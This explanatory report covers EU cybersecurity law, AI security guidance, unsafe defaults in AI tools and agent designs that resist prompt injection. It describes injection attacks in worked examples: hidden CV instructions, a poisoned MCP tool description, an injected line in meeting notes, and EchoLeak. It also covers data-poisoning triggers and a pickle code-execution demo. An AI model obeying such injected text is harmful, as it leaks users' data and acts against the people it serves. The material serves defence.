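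On 27 July 2026, the European Commission announced more detailed, non-binding guidance for makers, with 67 worked examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance explains when the Act covers online processing and open-source software, how to set a support period, and what counts as a "substantial modification".

The meaning of "substantial modification" matters because products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. For hardware, the date applies to each unit. ZVEI, a German industry association, points out in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that new units of existing models will have to comply, so a manufacturer can't keep producing an insecure camera just because it designed the model in 2024. Cameras already in people's homes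 can stay as they are, as under the UK's law.

National authorities will enforce the law. They can order a maker to withdraw or recall a product. If a maker breaks the main requirements, they can fine it up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must also carry out coordinated checks of particular types of product, and may buy samples without revealing who they are.

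### Small firms and open-source developers

For the 12-person company, the maximum fine could exceed several years' income. Authorities have to take a firm's size into account, and they can't fine a small firm for missing the 24-hour deadline. Small firms may also use a simplified form for their technical documents and pay lower assessment fees. The security requirements are the same for everyone, which is reasonable for customers because a password stolen from a small company does as much harm as one stolen from a large company.

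These concessions don't give small firms more security staff. ENISA surveyed small and medium-sized firms in February and March 2026 and found that size was the most consistent influence on their preparedness. Their weakest area overall was handling incidents and looking after products throughout their life, which the Act's reporting duties and support period require. At the June meeting, participants asked for practical tools and templates rather than more general guidelines. ZVEI, whose members include much larger companies, supports the Act's aim but objects to its very broad scope.

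Open-source developers worried that a law for manufacturers would make volunteers liable for code they give away. The final Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for, or to projects that nobody uses to make money. A company that builds a free library into its product is responsible for that product, including the library.

The Act creates a new legal category between volunteers and companies, the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. It must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report attacks on software it helps to develop, but authorities can't fine it. Stewards' duties begin in December 2027, according to the OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026).

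Volunteers may still get extra work. OpenSSF warns that a manufacturer may trace an attack to an open-source component and ask its maintainers for help. If hundreds of products use a library maintained by two volunteers, one attack could bring those volunteers hundreds of urgent questions. Manufacturers must share the fixes they write, which could save maintainers work, but the Eclipse Foundation is concerned that there is no deadline for doing so. The Commission is considering a fund for open-source maintenance in the EU's next long-term budget and a voluntary scheme for attesting to a project's security. The fund would help maintainers more directly, because attesting to a project's security doesn't fix its code.

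### Paperwork and cost

A company could write an impressive risk assessment for a badly built product. The White House made a similar complaint when it withdrew the American attestation rule. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this problem better than the American rule did, because the product itself must meet the requirements and inspectors can test whether it does. It is uncertain whether they will test often enough. Most makers will assess their own products, and the UK's regulator assessed only about 100 connected products in a year under a much simpler law.

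When the Commission proposed the Act in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost up to about €29 billion, or roughly 2 per cent of the market's turnover of about €1,485 billion. It estimated that companies would save €180 billion to €290 billion a year from fewer security incidents. The Act could therefore be worthwhile even if the savings were far smaller than predicted. But the savings depend on how many attacks the new requirements will prevent, and no maker has yet had to comply with them. The Commission's first full review is due by 11 December 2030. A useful review would compare similar products from before and after the requirements take effect.

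### AI products

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to AI products that include software or hardware for sale in the EU, just as it applies to other products. It usually does not apply to a chatbot that people use only on a website, as with other stand-alone online services.

Some products also count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which sets its own requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. To avoid making companies prove the same thing twice, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a product that meets the requirements in Annex I as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, provided its declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection. The maker must still satisfy the AI Act's other requirements.

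When the Cyber Resilience Act also covers a high-risk AI system, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies. An exception is meant to stop makers from using that procedure to avoid an outside check. For example, an AI system that manages part of a critical network might be high-risk under the AI Act, which could let its maker carry out the assessment, and also an important product under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessment of the system's security, the maker has to get one.

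Annex I was not designed around attacks that manipulate AI systems, and it doesn't mention prompt injection. A manufacturer must address such attacks under its general duty to assess risks and provide appropriate security, unless a standard covers them more specifically. The Commission is preparing guidance on how the two laws fit together, including their rules on reporting incidents. As of June, it aimed to adopt the guidance by the end of 2026.

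### Compensation for people harmed by software

Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act don't compensate people harmed by an insecure product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives them a stronger claim to compensation. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also covers software used over the internet, including some services that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out.

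People seeking compensation have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A maker can be liable for failing to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe, and it remains just as liable to the victim if a criminal exploited the flaw. Open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity is exempt.

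The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not property or data that people use only for work. If an attacker used a flaw in the password manager to destroy a customer's personal files, the customer could claim compensation. If the attacker used a stolen password to empty the customer's bank account, the directive probably wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. A business whose trade secrets leaked couldn't use it either. Insecure software causes many losses like these, so the directive gives makers less reason to improve security than its broad definition of a product might suggest.

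Annex I could make some claims easier to prove. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, the court must presume the product was defective, although the maker can try to rebut this. Claimants can rely on Annex I only for products it covers from December 2027. Courts will also have to decide which of its security requirements are safety requirements.

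## Official guidance for AI systems and the defaults AI tools shipped with

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to AI products, but its essential requirements don't mention attacks specific to AI. Since 2023, governments have addressed those attacks in voluntary guidance. Over the same period, developers released several popular AI tools with formats or settings that left users open to attack.

### What an AI system adds to ordinary software

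Suppose a retailer builds an assistant that reads customers' emails, drafts replies and issues small refunds. Most of it is ordinary software with ordinary flaws, but it also has three things that a conventional email program lacks.

The first is a model file. It holds the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which determine how the model turns an email into a reply. The retailer will probably download it from somebody else, and nobody can read the weights and tell what the model will do.

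The second is training data. The retailer might adjust the model using thousands of old emails and its staff's replies. An attacker who slips examples into that collection could teach the assistant to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase. This kind of attack is called data poisoning.

The third is behaviour that the model has learned and nobody has written down. A programmer can fix a router's parser by adding a missing length check, but there is no faulty line to correct when the assistant approves a bad refund. The retailer can either limit refunds outside the model or retrain it. Retraining may change other behaviour too, so the retailer then has to test everything again.

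*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) describes a "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data". That blurring makes prompt injection possible.

### The guidelines of November 2023

Agencies from 18 countries issued the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. The guidelines repeat the three general principles of that year's joint guidance and then follow an AI system through four stages:

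- Design: decide whether the task needs AI at all, model the threats, and restrict the actions the system can trigger. Scan and isolate models that come from outside.
- Development: check suppliers, document where data and models came from, and keep track of prompts and logs as assets worth protecting.
- Deployment: control access to the model, test it before release, and publish a cryptographic hash of each model file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
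- Operation: watch the system's inputs and behaviour, install updates automatically by default, and treat a major change to a model or its data as a new version that needs fresh tests.

A matching hash proves that the retailer received the file its supplier published, though the supplier's file may have been harmful from the start.

The agencies say that the safest setting should ideally be the only one. Where users need a choice, the default should resist common threats, and users should have to opt in to riskier capabilities. The agencies put this responsibility on the provider because its customers usually can't see enough of a model to judge the risk.

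The official guidance also allows an exception. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell customers about it and advise them how to use the component safely. The exception is reasonable, but it applies widely in AI because providers can't fully remove many of the best-known risks. A provider could use it to justify giving customers another hardening guide.

### What NIST, the UK and ETSI added

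The July 2024 document by Booth and colleagues supplements NIST's framework of secure development practices, which federal suppliers were then attesting that they followed. It adds one new practice, checking training data for poisoning and tampering before use, and new tasks for protecting that data and the model's weights. It recommends that developers allow only indirect access to weights and consider blocking all human access to them.

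The supplement covers how organisations build models and put them into products, but not how they run them. It has "no additions" for the task of choosing secure default settings. The general framework's advice on defaults still applies, but it was written for ordinary software and doesn't cover, for instance, which tools an assistant should be able to use before its owner grants any.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January 2025, is also voluntary. Its 13 principles cover the same four stages and add a fifth, the end of a system's life. Several of its demands have no close equivalent in older software guidance:

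- Record the source of public training data, including the web address and the time of collection. If someone discovers months later that a page was poisoned, the developer can check whether the model learned from it.
- Keep a log of changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.
- Manage the risk from abilities the product doesn't need, such as a model that accepts images in a service that handles only text.
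- Repeat the evaluations of a released model before building on it.
- Securely delete the data and configuration when retiring a model, and involve whoever controls the data.

The UK government always meant to turn the code into an international standard. ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification in April 2025 that expanded the 13 principles into 72 detailed ones that an organisation can track. The specification became a full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

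The code and the standard require developers to assess the risk whenever someone adds or changes a setting, and to give AI systems only the permissions they need on other systems, but neither requires a product to ship with safe settings. A developer who reads only the AI standard could follow every provision and still ship a server that needs no password. The UK government wrote its AI code as an addendum to the code for ordinary software, so it may have expected developers to learn about defaults from that code.

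### Guidance on agents in 2026

An AI agent chooses actions and carries them out with tools, so a mistake can lead to a wrong action as well as a bad answer. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guidance groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and accountability.

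One of its examples is an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, so the person has used the agent's permissions to destroy evidence they had no right to touch. Applying Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege would have prevented this, since installing patches doesn't require permission to delete logs.

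The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of people and other agents. They warn against checking permissions only when the agent starts. They also recommend requiring human approval for high-stakes actions and preventing agents from writing to logs. Most broadly, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. The retailer's assistant, which reads customers' emails and pays out money, would be hard to justify under that advice.

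A short passage headed "Secure by default" advises setting agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is a weaker form of the 1975 fail-safe default because it works only if the system detects the uncertainty, which it may not do when an attacker has deceived the model. The passage addresses both vendors and the organisations that deploy agents, so customers could end up doing configuration that the 2023 guidance intended for makers. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up with advice on using agents in cyber defence, including monitoring them live and having a way to halt them.

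### Model files that run code

A model file looks like pure data, but for years the usual format could contain a program. Python, the main language of AI development, can save almost any object in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and one of the instructions tells Python to call a function. This example is harmless:

```python
import os, pickle

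class Model:
    def __reduce__(self):          # how to rebuild this object:
        return (os.system, ("echo hello",))   # run a command

data = pickle.dumps(Model())       # save it
pickle.loads(data)                 # open it: the command runs
```

The saved file contains the name of the function, `os.system`, and the text to pass to it. Whoever opens the file runs the command on their computer, and the command can access everything they can. An attacker would replace `echo hello` with a command that installs malicious software, and could include real weights in the same file so that the model worked as advertised.

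Python's documentation warns programmers to open files in the pickle format only if they trust them. PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building models, nevertheless saved models in this format because it let researchers store an unusual model with one line of code and reopen it with another. The risk was small when colleagues exchanged files, but it grew when people began downloading models from strangers. In February 2024, the security firm JFrog reported about 100 models with hidden malicious code on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, though some may have been researchers' experiments.

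Hugging Face scans uploaded files for dangerous instructions, but scanners can miss them. In February 2025 another security firm, ReversingLabs, described two malicious models whose files were deliberately broken. The scanner failed on the broken files and did not flag them. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran on a victim's computer before Python reached the broken part.

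The lasting fix was safetensors, a file format with no executable instructions, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022. Each file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file contains the weights. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the code in 2023 and found no way for a file to run commands, although it did find smaller faults, which the developers fixed.

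NIST's supplement ranks these two approaches in the wrong order. It gives high priority to scanning models for malware, but mentions safer file formats only as something to "consider" under a low-priority task. That ranking applies to the whole task, which mostly concerns compilers, so NIST may never have weighed file formats separately. Still, a developer who followed the list in priority order would scan pickle files for malware before considering whether to avoid opening them at all. The 2023 guidelines were better on this point because they told developers to treat saved weights as untrusted code.

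A model downloaded in the safetensors format can still be untrustworthy, because its weights may be poisoned. Some models also come with separate Python code that the user must run. Hugging Face's main library runs this code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option.

PyTorch could not simply drop pickle because so many existing models used it. In late 2022 it added `weights_only`, a loading option that accepts numbers, text and other simple contents and rejects calls to functions outside an approved list. The option was off by default. PyTorch later warned users that this would change, and version 2.6 turned it on by default in January 2025.

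Some older models then failed to load, usually because their creators had saved a whole Python object along with the weights. The error message gives instructions for approving the particular types a file needs, and also lists `weights_only=False` as a way to remove the restriction. The second remedy is quicker, but anyone who copies it without thinking loses the protection, as Office users do when they click "Enable content". Still, the restriction stays on unless someone changes the code, so people who have never heard of pickle now get the safer behaviour.

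In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that a specially made file could run commands in version 2.5.1 and earlier even with the restricted mode, `weights_only`, switched on (CVE-2025-32434). Those affected included careful users who had turned on the option as advised. Version 2.6 had already fixed the flaw, so everyone who had received the new default was protected. The restricted mode has to block every dangerous use of a format that was built to call functions, and one oversight is enough to make it unsafe. The safetensors format cannot call functions, so its developers have much less to get right.

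### The Model Context Protocol

A model needs connections to email, files and databases before it can act on them. A common connection method reduces the software needed to link 5 AI applications to 20 services from as many as 100 separate connectors to 25 pieces, one for each application and each service. Anthropic released such a method, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that have adopted it.

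An MCP server is a program that gives a model tools, such as one for searching a calendar. The first version of the protocol had no rules for checking who was using a server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, its designers expected a single application to talk to a server process on the same computer. Omitting the checks made sense in that setting, because the application starts the server itself and exchanges text with it directly, so no one else can connect. Requiring a login would only have made the new protocol harder to try.

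But the first version of the protocol also let servers accept connections over a network, and developers soon put them on the internet. An outsider who found a server with no login could use its tools just as the owner's assistant did. Anthropic had published the protocol a year after helping with the 2023 guidelines, which advised making the safest settings the default.

In March 2025 the protocol's maintainers adopted OAuth, a common standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without handing over their password. The program instead receives a token, which it shows to the server. In June they required client programs to request a token for one named server, so that a dishonest server could not use it elsewhere. The July 2026 revision, which the project's announcement describes as the largest since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026), brings the rules closer to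 how companies already use OAuth. It also forbids clients from reusing their credentials with a different authorisation server, according to the accompanying list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These changes improve security for servers that check who is calling, but not for servers whose developers never added a check.

The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, before the protocol's latest revision, found that authorisation was still optional. Many servers had no authentication at all, and those that had it often failed to distinguish between permission to read data and to delete it. The protocol also didn't require tokens to expire, so a stolen token might work for a long time. The agency compared MCP to early web protocols, which were also flexible and left security to whoever used them.

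Counts of open servers are small and fairly old. In July 2025 the security firm Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools without requiring a login. If those 119 were a random sample, fewer than about 2.5 per cent of the servers would have required one. But servers that require a login expose less information and are harder for a scan to recognise, so open servers were probably overrepresented among the 1,862. Trend Micro used a different method that month and counted 492 servers with neither authentication nor encryption. A server that lists its tools openly may still not let a stranger run them, and some servers offer only public information.

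The NSA gives a good reason to be cautious about servers that don't require a login. A developer might put up an unrestricted weather server, which is harmless, and later extend it to look up information about people at a location. That personal data would then be public without anyone having decided to publish it, because the developer chose not to require a login when the server only provided weather data.

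Keeping a server on one computer isn't always enough either. MCP Inspector, a tool that developers use to test servers, ran locally and accepted commands without authentication. A web page open in the developer's browser could send it instructions and take over the machine (CVE-2025-49596). Version 0.14.1 fixed this in June 2025 by requiring, by default, a secret token that the tool generates each time it starts. Developers hardly notice the token, so the fix kept most of the convenience that had justified leaving authentication out.

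A login would protect a server from strangers, but it wouldn't protect users from a dishonest server. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server offered a harmless tool at installation, then later changed the tool's description to include hidden instructions that made the assistant leak WhatsApp messages. Many applications ask for consent when a user first connects a server and don't ask again if its tools change.

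According to TechInformed, the specification states that the protocol cannot itself enforce consent, privacy or the safety of tools, and leaves these to the software that implements it. This is true of any protocol, because a protocol is a set of written rules and cannot run checks. But the specification also sets the requirements that software must meet to comply. It could require authentication for any server reachable over a network, and the official software development kits could block such a server from starting without authentication unless the developer explicitly asked for a public server.

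### Model servers and personal agents

Ollama is a free program that runs language models on the user's own computer. Other programs on the machine can send it text and get a reply without an account or password. By default it listens only for connections from the same computer, which makes it easy to try and, for most people, reasonably safe. A password would add little protection on a laptop with one user, since any program running as that user could read it.

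The owner can change one setting to make Ollama accept connections from other machines, for example to use a powerful desktop from a laptop. Ollama's own server has no built-in login, so if the computer is also directly reachable from the internet, anyone can use its processor and list or delete its models.

Some owners expose Ollama without ever changing the setting. Many people run it in Docker, which packages a program in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own internal network address. Ollama has to accept connections from outside the container to be usable, so its Docker version accepts them from anywhere. The standard command for starting it then opens the same port on every network address of the host computer. This usually exposes nothing to the internet on a laptop behind a home router, but it can expose Ollama to the whole internet on a rented server with a public address.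 Docker's network rules can also bypass a firewall that the owner thought would block those connections.

SentinelLABS and Censys, which study internet threats, reported in January 2026 that they had seen about 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. This cumulative total could count a computer more than once if its home connection changed address, and it includes hosts that were online only briefly. Nearly half the hosts offered models that can request the use of tools. Ollama only passes such a request to another program, which decides whether to carry it out, so this finding is less alarming than it sounds.

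An exposed personal agent is more dangerous because it carries out actions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, became very popular in January 2026. It runs on the owner's computer, takes orders through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can read files and run commands. Censys found 21,639 OpenClaw installations visible on the internet on 31 January. In February SecurityScorecard, another security firm, reported more than 135,000. The two firms searched in different ways, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of growth. Many of the visible installations required a token, so a stranger could find the login page but not necessarily get in.

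The ordinary ways of starting these programs differ in how much the owner has to do to expose them:

| Installation | Default | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, installed directly | Same computer only, no password | The owner opens it to other machines |
| Ollama in Docker | All network addresses, no password | Running the standard command on a public server |
| OpenClaw, installed directly | Same computer only | The owner opens it to other machines or puts it behind a web server |
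| OpenClaw in Docker | Open to the local network, with a token | Running it on a public server; the token still protects it |

The first row mainly describes an unsafe change by the user, and the second an unsafe default. The third is harder to classify. Early versions of OpenClaw trusted any connection from the same computer. Some owners who wanted to reach their agent from elsewhere put it behind a reverse proxy, a web server that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. Because the proxy ran on the same computer, OpenClaw treated every visitor as the owner. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found hundreds of control pages on the internet that January, some completely open. The owners had made the change, but they had no reason to expect it to disable the login.

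In a release at the end of January, Steinberger's OpenClaw project removed the option to run without authentication. The release also fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-25253) that let a malicious link steal the owner's token, even if the agent accepted only local connections. Owners who had already installed the software had to update it to get either protection.

Scans can't show which row an exposed installation belongs to, since an open port looks the same whoever opened it. Developers can reduce both kinds of exposure without making local use any harder. Since 2016, Redis, a database that had the same problem, has answered only programs on the same computer if its owner has set no password and hasn't chosen which addresses it should listen on. It sends everyone else an error message explaining how to open it safely.

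## Designing AI agents that withstand prompt injection

Prompt injection means putting instructions in material that an AI system reads, in the hope that the system will follow them. A login can keep strangers away from an agent's tools, but they can still email the agent. The retailer's assistant from the previous section has to read messages from anyone who claims to be a customer, and one of those messages might tell it to refund every recent order. Developers have made models much better at resisting prompt injection, but they have not found a way to rule it out.

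### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. When a customer emails a retailer's AI agent, the retailer's software combines the developer's instructions, a list of tools and the email into a single sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and the model has been trained to give the developer's instructions priority. But the model processes the email's tokens in the same way as the developer's, so the markers influence its predictions without guaranteeing that it will ignore instructions in the email.

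In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security specialists misjudge prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection. In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may follow that instruction. SQL injection also turns data into instructions, but parameterised queries stop it completely by keeping the two apart. Language models do not separate data from instructions, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the same way.

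A database never needs to execute a customer's name as a command, but the retailer's assistant often has to act on a customer's email. For example, "Please send a replacement to my new address" is a legitimate instruction in untrusted text. Reliably labeling the customer's words would therefore not be enough, because the model would still have to decide which of the customer's requests to grant.

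David C's "never" applies to current language models, and a future model might have a real boundary. But the record on a related problem is discouraging. Small changes to a picture can make an image-recognition system misidentify it, and researchers have not solved this in more than a decade of work.

David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with little authority tricks into using its greater authority for them, as happened when the patching agent deleted firewall logs for a person outside the IT department. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model remains confusable, so its developers have to plan for attacks that succeed. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

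Microsoft had to repair a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the flaw, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), let an attacker extract data without the victim doing anything. Broadly, a stranger's message could reach the model alongside confidential files, and the model's answer could be used to send information out. Closing that route repaired the product, but the model could still mistake data for instructions.

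### Training models to resist

Developers make injection less likely to work by training models to put the developer's instructions first, marking outside text so that the model can recognise it, and scanning incoming text for attacks. David C reports that Microsoft made injection harder by marking outside text, but warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. Researchers have broken many earlier defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

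OpenAI now automates the search for new attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built to attack the company's other models before release. OpenAI trained it through self-play, rewarding it for successful attacks, and used its attacks to train other models to resist them. OpenAI reports six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

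An indirect attack reaches the model in material it receives through a tool, such as a malicious email, and succeeds far more often than a direct one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which show that about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones succeeded. For GPT-6 Sol in October, Cross gives success rates equivalent to 0.01 and 2.87 per cent. If OpenAI used the same tests both times, the indirect rate fell by about a quarter in two months.

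Anthropic's models have improved too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan.

As TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages measure how often attacks succeeded in test environments, not the chance of a real break-in. Real attackers may be less skilled than GPT-Red, and many agents have nothing worth stealing. But an attacker can easily try many targets. If the 2.87 per cent rate held for real email, someone who sent one malicious message to each of 1,000 companies would succeed at about 29 of them.

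Repeated attempts against one target also raise the risk. VentureBeat reports results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its models at the time. Without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1 per cent after 200 attempts.

The success rate rises more slowly than it would if each attempt were independent. In that case, a 17.8 per cent chance per attempt would give an attacker a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts (1 − 0.822²⁴). Some of the test situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so further attempts against them achieved little. A low success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed, so developers should publish both rates.

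The choice of attacks matters even more. In March 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that sophisticated attempts succeeded roughly half the time before they triggered its countermeasures (Lang, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*). *FrontierBreach*, published in November by the security firm PromptArmor, used long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which no other known test had breached. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming results, but longer tasks give an attacker more material to hide instructions in.

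Better training still helps because it makes attacks harder to develop and less likely to succeed, but it doesn't limit the damage when one does succeed. If an assistant has enough access to empty a company's bank account and resists 97 per cent of attacks, one of the other 3 per cent may still empty the account.

### Restricting an agent that has read untrusted text

Researchers have therefore looked for designs that stay safe even if an attacker completely deceives the model. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They describe six patterns for narrower agents, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The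 patterns differ in how much an attacker can still influence.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside material | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
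| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that document's answer wrong |
| Dual model | A model with no tools reads outside text; the model with tools handles the results only as placeholders | Change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses tool-less models to read text | Change the values that the program handles |
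| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

Map-reduce limits what an attacker can do through a malicious file. For example, an employee might ask an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also controls the email tool, instructions in a malicious file can make it collect other documents and send them to an attacker. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a malicious file can still get that file included with the invoices, but the attacker could have done the same by writing an invoice.

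Planning first also protects an employee who asks an agent to send today's schedule to the boss. Before it reads any appointments, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss, so a stranger's calendar invitation can't redirect the email. The invitation can still change the email's contents, which could do harm if it adds a false meeting or a link to a fake login page.

Context minimisation deals with dishonest users. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to make it offer a large discount. The software turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's words, and has the model write a reply from the search results.

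Every pattern limits what an agent can do. A customer-service agent that can only link to an order, the password page or the payment settings is immune to prompt injection through its tools' results, but it can't resolve an unusual complaint. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the patterns to ten kinds of agent. They matched four patterns to an assistant that organises files, but only the dual-model pattern to a software-engineering agent, which has to read other people's code and carry out long, varied tasks.

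### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a fuller design called CaMeL in 2025. It follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on where information came from and where it may go.

Suppose Maya, an office manager, asks an AI agent to send budget.xlsx to the company's auditor, whose address is in meeting-notes.txt. One of the twelve people who can edit the notes has added an instruction for AI assistants to email the payroll file to an outside address. An ordinary agent would read the notes and Maya's request as one sequence of text, so it might follow the added instruction.

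In CaMeL, a planning model reads Maya's request and the list of tools, but none of the files. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
address = ask_reader(notes, "What is the auditor's email address?")
budget = read_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. It is ordinary software that contains no language model, so nobody can persuade it of anything. It works through the program in this order:

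1. It opens the notes and labels their contents with their source, a file that twelve people can edit.
2. It gives the notes to a second model, the reader, which has no tools. The reader returns an email address, and the interpreter labels the address as coming from the notes.
3. It opens the budget and records who already has permission to read it.
4. Before it sends the email, it uses these labels to check a rule that somebody has written for the email tool.

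The planning model never sees the notes or the address. In its program, `address` is only a name for whatever the reader returns. The rule for sending attachments might be:

```python
def may_send(to, attachment):
    return typed_by_user(to) or can_already_read(to, attachment)
```

The line about the payroll file has no effect, because Maya's program contains no step that opens that file and the reader has no tool for opening it. Cleverer wording wouldn't change this, since text in the notes can't add a step to a program that the planning model has already finished.

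An attacker might do better by replacing the auditor's address with another one. The reader would return the false address, and the program would run to its last line as planned. Only the rule stops this attack, because Maya didn't type the address and its owner has no permission to read the budget. A dual-model agent without such a rule would protect its planning model from the notes but still send the budget to the false address.

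The same rule can block Maya's legitimate request. If the auditor doesn't yet have access to the budget, the interpreter can't tell the auditor's address from an attacker's, because both come from a file that twelve people can edit. It has to refuse or ask Maya to confirm. Maya could avoid this by typing the address herself, but the assistant was partly meant to save her that work.

### Where CaMeL falls short

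The email rule took one line, but an agent for a whole company might have tools for payments, contracts, staff records and building access, each of which needs its own definition of a safe action. The rules must be strict enough to keep information from leaking without interrupting legitimate work. Whoever writes them needs to understand the business as well as the software, which many small firms will find difficult.

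CaMeL also works badly when the plan depends on untrusted text. If Maya asks her assistant to do whatever the latest email from a supplier requests, the planning model can't write the program without knowing what the email contains. Even her simpler request can have the same problem. If the notes list two auditors, or the address has moved to another file, the program has no step for that case. The planning model can't read the notes and adapt without being exposed to the text that CaMeL keeps away from it.

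Untrusted data can also affect an agent's actions through the conditions in its program. The program "If the notes mention that the audit is over, delete the draft report" has fixed steps, but anyone who can edit the notes can decide whether the report is deleted. The interpreter therefore has to treat the deletion as depending on the notes, even though the delete command contains no text from them.

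None of these designs protects against false information. If an attacker can edit the budget itself, CaMeL will send the altered figures to the intended auditor. If an injected line distorts the reader's summary of a long report, Maya may make a bad decision even though the agent took no forbidden action.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Many developers will not write their own interpreter, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives them a simpler test. It lists three properties that are dangerous in combination:

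- the agent processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should find another reliable way to check them.

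Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the owner's private emails. The developer can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three properties. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work in a test account with no private data, or have a person check each new message before it goes to an untrusted recipient.

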